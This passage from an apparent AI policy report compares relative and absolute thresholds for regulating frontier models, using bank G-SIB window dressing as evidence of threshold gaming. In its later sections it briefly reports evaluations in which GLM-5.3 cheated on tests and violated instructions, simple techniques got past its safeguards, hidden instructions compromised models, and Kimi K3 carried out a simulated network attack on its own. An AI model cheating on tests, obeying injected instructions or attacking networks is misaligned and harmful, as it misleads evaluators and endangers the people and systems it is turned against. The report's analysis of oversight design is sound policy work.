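Scores fell by an average of 0.3 basis points in the last quarter of the year at banks that did not have to report. The fall was about 3 points greater at banks that did, and another 8 points greater at G-SIBs, for a total of nearly 12 points at G-SIBs. Among the reporting banks, those within 20 or 30 points of a bucket line reduced their scores by about 8 points more than the rest. This is better evidence of gaming than the average fall, because a levy or slow business at Christmas gives a bank no particular reason to cut its score more when it is near a bucket line.

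Garcia and colleagues repeated the exercise with data on 166 banks across the EU up to early 2020, and estimated a larger fall for G-SIBs, of nearly 20 points. Some reduced their scores by more than 70 points, which is most of the width of a bucket. Six G-SIBs dropped into a lower bucket at every year-end from 2015 to 2019 and returned to the higher one by the end of March.

Their main estimate is that, without the year-end fall, ten banks would have been in a higher bucket in at least one year and three more would have joined the list. The second figure is less certain because only one of the three banks showed the full pattern of a dip followed by a recovery. The other two may just have been shrinking or growing.

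Garcia and colleagues also had the same problem as an AI developer under a margin rule. They couldn't calculate a European bank's score for September without knowing what American and Asian banks held then, and they had only year-end totals, so they tried several assumptions about the missing figures. When they assumed that the worldwide totals fell by 15% in the last quarter, and estimated the year-end scores in the same way as the others, the number of affected banks fell from 9 to 5. Window dressing by some banks can hide window dressing by others, because each bank's share stays the same when they all shrink together. Window dressing also puts pressure on banks that would rather not do it, since a bank's score rises when its competitors shrink.

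The strongest evidence that the G-SIB rules cause some of this behaviour comes from Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024). *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* uses data on 70 of the largest banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. It compares banks close to a bucket line with banks further away, before and after the extra capital requirements began in 2016. The two groups behaved much alike before the requirements began, but afterwards the banks close to a line cut their year-end derivatives significantly more.

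Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives to the G-SIB rules. That half is about €30 trillion in face value, or 5% of the world total. Face value greatly exaggerates the money at risk, because it is only the sum used to calculate payments. The reaction is still surprisingly large for an indicator that makes up less than 7% of the score. They also found an effect in the same direction for repos, a form of very short-term secured lending, but those results were less robust.

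The practice has continued. *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam, 2025), a study of banks around the world for Germany's central bank, found that G-SIBs reduce the relevant year-end exposures by roughly twice as much as other banks and reverse the cuts early in the new year. The pattern was again strongest among banks near a bucket line.

### Averages instead of a single day

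All of these banks knew the measurement date in advance, so the obvious remedy is to measure on more dates. In a consultation paper, *Global systemically important banks* (2024), the Basel Committee called window dressing unacceptable and proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values. The International Banking Federation (2024), an industry group, opposed daily or monthly averaging because of the operational work and because it thought the costs would outweigh the benefits.

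Experience with the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, suggests that averaging reduces gaming. European banks could calculate the ratio from their positions on the last day of the quarter, while banks in some other places had to average over every day. A study cited by Naylor and colleagues found that European banks withdrew from repo markets at the end of the quarter much more than the others did. Garcia and colleagues report that much of the window dressing in the United States disappeared in the 1980s, when regulators began to use quarterly averages instead of quarter-end values.

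Garcia and colleagues also recommend that supervisors use more judgement. In exceptional cases, supervisors can already add a bank that scores below 130 to the G-SIB list. An AI supervisor with that power could cover a model that its developer had obviously kept just under the cutoff, but developers would lose some of the certainty that a published cutoff gives them.

### Staying below an absolute threshold

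French employment law shows how companies behave under an absolute threshold. Many duties, such as setting up certain workers' committees, begin at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found an unusually large number just below 50 employees, with a sharp drop at 50. It estimated that the rules cost firms above the threshold about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

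The French firms and the window-dressing banks both responded to a threshold. The Basel threshold is fixed at 130, and banks tried to stay below it even though their scores are relative. The two cases are too different to show which kind of rule companies game more, because the industries, the costs and the ease of changing size all differ.

These ways of avoiding a rule differ in what the public gets in return. A French firm that stays at 49 employees is smaller all year, and the economy loses whatever it would have produced by growing. A bank that shrinks on 31 December is back to its usual size within weeks, so its failure in March would do as much damage as before. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP is like the French firm, because its model stays slightly weaker than it might have been unless the developer makes up the difference with better methods.

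### The Federal Reserve's fixed coefficients

The United States uses the Basel method to decide which American banks are G-SIBs, but adds a second score when it sets their extra capital. For the first score, the Federal Reserve (2015) divides each bank's amounts by yearly totals for the world's 75 largest banking organisations and certain others. For the second, it multiplies the amounts by coefficients that it derived from past totals and does not update every year. The second score also counts a bank's reliance on short-term funding instead of how hard its services are to replace. Each bank must meet the higher of the two resulting capital requirements.

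The Federal Reserve fixed the coefficients mainly to make a bank's second score predictable. A bank can calculate that score from its own accounts, and the score falls when the bank reduces its own risk, whatever its competitors do. In the earlier example, Bank X would have stayed at 125 when the other banks shrank. Fixed coefficients also remove a distortion from exchange rates. The Basel method converts every amount into euros, and Behn and colleagues mention research showing that when a country's currency falls against the euro, the scores of its banks fall too, even though their business is the same.

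Fixed coefficients cause a problem when the whole industry grows. Suppose Bank X and all its competitors expand by 30%. Its relative score stays at 125 because its share is unchanged, but its fixed-coefficient score rises to 162.5. If the second score decided which banks were G-SIBs, Bank X would become one, and the list would get longer with every year of growth until someone changed the coefficients. The Federal Reserve avoids this by using the relative score to identify G-SIBs. Growth still raises the capital requirement, which is the banking equivalent of the workload problem under a fixed compute threshold.

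An AI supervisor could divide the job in the same way, using a relative rule to decide which developers are covered and each developer's own figures to set its duties. A rival's release could then change whether a developer is covered, but not how strict its duties are.

### Three banks in every country

A top-k rule has applied to banks since November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of the euro area's most important banks. One test is an absolute threshold, which covers banks with more than €30 billion in assets. The ECB also supervises at least the three most significant banks in each participating country, even if all of them are below that threshold, unless particular circumstances justify an exception.

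A country's third-largest bank has little prospect of gaming its way down the ranking, because it would have to become smaller than the fourth-largest, which could mean selling a large part of its business. Garcia and colleagues found something similar among banks that national authorities had designated as domestically important. These banks have such large shares of their home markets that they have little room to lower their requirements, and their year-end behaviour didn't differ systematically from that of other reporting banks.

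The gaps at the top of the AI rankings are often so small that a developer might drop a place by changing a setting. A top-3 rule for AI models would therefore be easier to game than the ECB's rule, even if the wording were almost the same. A ranking of developers by yearly spending would be more like the ECB's rule, because a company cannot easily cut its spending below a rival's without slowing its work.

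A bank that no longer meets any of the ECB's tests normally stays under ECB supervision until it has failed them all for three years in a row, so briefly failing them gains it nothing. Three years would be far too long for an AI margin rule meant to limit the supervisor's workload, since the average model would otherwise stay covered for less than a year. A delay of a few months would still discourage a developer from dropping out of the ranking for a week.

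### From banks to AI developers

The G-SIB list is good evidence that a relative rule can keep the number of supervised companies steady for 15 years while the industry grows. It also shows that companies react to exactly where the cutoff is and exactly when they are measured. AI developers would probably do the same if enough money depended on it.

Developers would use different methods, though. A bank can halve its lending to other banks in December and restore it in January, but a developer cannot temporarily reduce the compute used in a finished training run. It can change when a model officially exists, which operations count towards its training compute, and the settings under which an evaluator tests it. A rule that ranks models by compute would need protection mainly against the first two.

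AI supervisors would also start with much worse data than bank supervisors have. Banks file audited accounts and standard supervisory reports every quarter. Economists used these reports to detect the window dressing, and Garcia and colleagues used them to approximate the banks' official year-end scores closely. For AI models, outsiders often have no compute figure at all, so if a leading developer misreported its compute by a third to move the threshold, an outside researcher would have no way to notice. Supervisors would need to have audits in place before using a relative rule.

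The Basel process would also be too slow for AI. The list published in November 2026 sets capital requirements that begin in January 2028, and if it follows the same schedule as the 2025 list, it uses figures from the end of 2025, two years before the requirements begin. Banks change so slowly that the ranking is still roughly right by then, but at a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, the largest AI training run would become about 21 times as large in two years.

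The concentration of the two industries also matters. JPMorgan, the highest-ranked bank, is in the fourth bucket, so its score is between 430 and 529 points, or about 5% of the total. If it halved its business, every other bank's share would rise by only 2% or 3%. Under a margin rule for AI, one company's figure determines the threshold, which gives that company far more influence over its rivals than any bank has. This is a good reason to measure the margin from several leading models or from a total.

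How strongly developers would want to use that influence is harder to judge. An evaluation costs very little compared with a training run, and nothing in AI law yet resembles a €2 billion difference in capital. Time could matter more than money, because a typical lead on Epoch's index lasts about seven weeks and a mandatory 30-day review before release would take up more than half of it. A developer would have a strong commercial reason to finish a model on the other side of a reset date if that avoided the review.

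## Risk below the frontier, and definitions that combine both kinds of test

A margin rule can stop covering a dangerous model even if no developer games it. In the ten-model example, Red's 180-unit release removed Model E and two others from coverage without making any of them safer.

Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between relative and absolute thresholds depends not only on a steady count but also on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute used to train it or from the amount relative to the frontier. Lawmakers seem to have absolute risk in mind, since the House bill defines a catastrophe by deaths and property damage, without comparing the model with any other.

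Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is an example of a dangerous model behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, examined it with CAISI in July 2026. They gave it access to a simulated corporate network and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

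A relative rule can also cover too many models, because it includes the leading ones even if they are harmless. Kumar and Manning count seven models that a margin of one order of magnitude would have covered in 2020. None of them had used more than 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of today's American threshold, yet their developers would have had to evaluate them for catastrophic risk. Maldonado calls such over-inclusion a compliance tax and adds that it blurs the line between frontier models and the many other capable AI systems.

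### What evaluators learn from the leaders

Supporters of a relative rule can reply that new dangers appear first in the leading models, so a small team of evaluators learns the most by testing those. Results on cyberattacks support this. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes a set of long attack scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. A supervisor who tested only the leading models would have had a few months' warning.

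The reply works less well if the law ranks models by compute. A narrow margin can then leave out the most capable model, as it would have left out GPT-5, and the law would miss any new danger that this model is the first to pose.

Evaluators can also use what they learn about a leading model to predict what its followers will be able to do. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a test of flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, managed 56. Anyone who had studied Mythos would have had a good idea of what GLM-5.3 could do on this test.

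Other abilities are harder to predict in this way. On 41 tasks from the same benchmark, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which was the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. From that result alone, few people would have expected Kimi K3 to complete the network attack.

Safeguards differ even more between developers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI independently found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, helped with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared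 with.

A developer's own training also affects how its model behaves. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, by Pogorelec (2026), reports that Irregular's tests found GLM-5.3 had violated its instructions. Testing Mythos could not have revealed that. In results from the start-up Gray Swan, hidden instructions compromised an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. Closed models can also do badly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a cheating rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Tests of the leading models are therefore a fair guide to what followers may soon be able to do, but a poor one to whether their developers have made them safe.

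### Time to adapt

A dangerous ability may matter less once society has had time to prepare for it. Heim and Koessler list such adaptation among the factors that should influence where a threshold is set. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. By the time GLM-5.3 came out with similar abilities, defenders had had several months to fix those vulnerabilities.

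In cybersecurity, the risk from an older model depends partly on newer ones, because defenders can use them to find the same flaws first. This argument is much weaker for biological weapons. A better model may speed up the design of a vaccine, but the vaccine still has to be tested, manufactured and given to millions of people.

Even software takes time to repair, and users remain exposed until a fix reaches them. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

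Open models help defenders as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The article also cites the view that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

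A margin rule stops covering a model once competitors are far enough ahead, even if hospitals have not yet updated their software. If adaptation is the reason for ending coverage, the law could instead require evidence of adaptation, but someone would have to collect and judge that evidence for each danger.

### Models that nobody can recall

When a rule stops covering a closed model, the developer can still watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model loses these options for good once people have downloaded the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that users can often remove a model's trained refusals. A supervisor therefore has its best chance to influence an open-weight model before the weights are released, and loses that chance if the rule doesn't cover the model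 then.

Low running costs add to the danger. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that gets about as far. If Kimi K3 costs about as much to run as GLM-5.2, ten attempts would cost under $500, so an attacker could easily afford to use it even if only one attempt in ten succeeded.

Risk below the frontier is a reason to doubt relative rules, but it doesn't support a threshold of 10^26 operations, because the absolute thresholds now in law would also miss many of these models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 each used about half as much compute as the European threshold and about a twentieth of the American one. Their developers are Chinese, so a foreign supervisor may have little power over them under any definition. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary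 review scheme doesn't cover open models so far.

### The open-weight lag and a five-point margin

How often a relative rule would miss open models depends on how far they trail the leaders. On Epoch's capabilities index, a five-point margin still represents about four months of progress. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 16 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier. The leaders have changed again since then, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models as the highest scorers on the index.

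Epoch estimated in May that the best open models were also four months behind on average in the first part of 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. A four-month lag suggests that open models would arrive right at the edge of the margin, but a margin rule depends on the gap in points on a particular day. The average gap in 2026 was eight points, which is beyond that edge.

The next table applies a five-point margin to five open models on the day each came out. The calculation is original to this report and uses scores from Epoch's May 2026 data.

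| Open model | Released | Score | Leading model and score | Cutoff | Points below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | 148.5 | 2.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | 144.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 149.2 | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 149.2 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 146.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.9 | 150.9 | 4.3 |
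| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 152.7 | 1.1 |

The rule would never have covered any of them. Kimi K2.6 was more capable than GPT-5, which had led the index eight months earlier.

A newer open model has come closer to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. If the lag at release also held on Epoch's index, a margin equivalent to four months would have covered the model for about two months, then dropped it while downloaded copies remained in use. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind at release and would have been outside the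 margin from the start.

The lag on cyberattacks seems to be longer. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. These estimates don't show whether the lag is growing again, because AISI and Epoch use different tests.

The true lag may also be longer than public tests suggest. *how far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which developers cannot practise on. Chinese developers could also fall further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* mentions an estimated lag of nine months if the leading American companies make distillation harder. A longer lag would give defenders more time,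 but it would also put more open models outside any given margin.

A ten-point margin would have covered all five models in the table, but to include these few open models, the supervisor would have had to oversee at least 11 more models than under a five-point margin, most of them closed. Epoch's May data include at least 10 models within five points of GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader at the time, and at least 21 within ten.

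It would take less work to rank open models separately and evaluate each one that is about to become the most capable open model. In the table, only Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 scored higher than the open models listed before them. Such a rule would treat open models more strictly than closed ones with the same score, and developers of open models would contest that. The justification would be that nobody can undo the release of an open model.

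### A floor, a cap and two levels of duty

A drafter can also combine absolute and relative tests. For instance, a law could set an absolute floor of 10^26 FLOP, below which it covers no model whatever its rank, and cover at most the 15 largest models above it. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, this law would have covered all 7 models above the floor at the end of 2025 and 15 out of 24 a year later.

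The floor keeps harmless models from being covered merely because they lead the field, provided the drafter sets it at the right level. Smaller developers also know that a model below the floor is exempt whatever their rivals do. But once more than 15 models are above the floor, the cap excludes some that the drafter had considered large enough to worry about.

Another design keeps an absolute threshold for reporting and uses a relative rule only to choose models for full evaluation. Kumar and Manning mention a similar option, in which governments lighten the burden on less risky models while building the capacity to supervise more of them. The design also fits Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter. They would allow precautionary duties based on compute alone, as long as the supervisor can lift them when they prove unnecessary.

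Suppose reading and checking one model's yearly report takes four working days, or about 0.2 person-months. The imaginary agency has 120 person-months of staff time a year, and a full evaluation takes eight.

| Models above 10^26 | Person-months spent on reports | Full evaluations possible |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (Kumar and Manning's median, end of 2026) | 5 | 14 |
| 81 (their median, end of 2028) | 16 | about 13 |
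| 235 (Epoch's median for 2030) | 47 | 9 |

The number of models grows tenfold, but the agency still has time for almost two-thirds as many evaluations. The reports would also give it the compute figures it needs to rank the models. A developer that drops out of the top few to avoid an evaluation would still have to report, so the agency would at least know about the model.

Covering models like Kimi K2.5 would require a much lower reporting threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Reports from all of them would take 33 person-months and leave time for about 11 evaluations, and Kimi K2.5 would still be exempt. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users as a second test, so that the law also covers the most widely used models. That could help after a model's release, but nobody knows beforehand how many users it will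 have.

### Designating a model outside the rule

Letting regulators designate individual models could fill some of these gaps. The European Commission can already do this for models below its threshold, and bank supervisors can add a bank with a low score to the G-SIB list. Developers are wary of this power because a model can become subject to duties without exceeding any published threshold.

Published criteria would reduce the uncertainty, and evaluators could develop them by testing the leading models. For example, when a leading model first completes the simulated network attack, the supervisor could announce that it may designate any later model that does the same. What evaluators learn from the leading models would then become an absolute test for later ones, and this test would have covered Kimi K3.

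But the number of designated models would grow as the technology spread. Four closed models had already completed the attack in earlier tests, so Kimi K3 was at least the fifth. The supervisor would also have to act quickly. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Designation works best alongside early reporting, because officials who first learn of a model from its launch announcement cannot designate it in time.

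The next table compares the four designs, including continuing duties for dropped-out models, by the same criteria as the simpler rules.

| Design | Size of the covered population | Certainty for developers | Gaming | Risk below the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute floor with a top-k cap | Never more than k | Full below the floor; above it, depends on rivals | Variants can still fill places | Drops models once the cap is full |
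| Reporting above a threshold, evaluation for the top few | Reports grow, evaluations do not | Full for reporting, less for evaluation | Avoiding evaluation leaves the reporting duty in place | The supervisor knows about the models but doesn't test them |
| Continuing duties after a model drops out | Grows every year | High once a model is covered | Little to gain from leaving the ranking | Includes only models that were once near the frontier |
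| Power to designate | Depends on the criteria | Low without published criteria | Harder, because officials can respond | Can include any model that officials know about in time |

### Constant size or lasting coverage

Duties that continue are the most direct answer to the original objection. If Model E remains dangerous after a larger model comes out, the law can keep the duties for Model E in force, but the number of covered models then starts to grow again.

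On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a margin of one order of magnitude would capture about 15 new models a year from 2025. If duties never end and developers withdraw no models, the supervisor would oversee about 60 models by the end of 2028, although only about a dozen would be within the margin at any moment. This total is rough because it adds up medians, but it is about three-quarters of the 81 models forecast to be above 10^26 by then. The total grows more slowly than under the absolute threshold because the number of models added each year doesn't rise.

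While new models keep arriving, a drafter cannot both hold the number of covered models constant and cover each model permanently. If 15 models enter each year, the number covered can stay at 15 only if models leave after one year on average. If models never leave, a list with 15 places is full after the first year, and the supervisor cannot add a model in the second year, however dangerous it is.

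The agency's workload can grow much more slowly than the number of models if the continuing duties are light. At 0.2 person-months each, 60 models would take up 12 person-months a year, as much as one and a half full evaluations. If 15 models were added each year, there would be 150 after ten years, and they would take up 30 person-months a year, or a quarter of the agency's staff time. The agency could keep evaluating new models for a long time before it needed more people, though developers would have to pay for compliance on a growing number of old models.

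Continuing duties would not have applied to the five open models in the earlier table, because a five-point margin would never have covered them. A developer can end its duties for a closed model by withdrawing it from service, which gradually shortens the list. An open model that was covered would stay on the list, because no one can withdraw it. Yet its developer could do little about an incident except warn people and publish a safer version, which attackers would have no reason to use.
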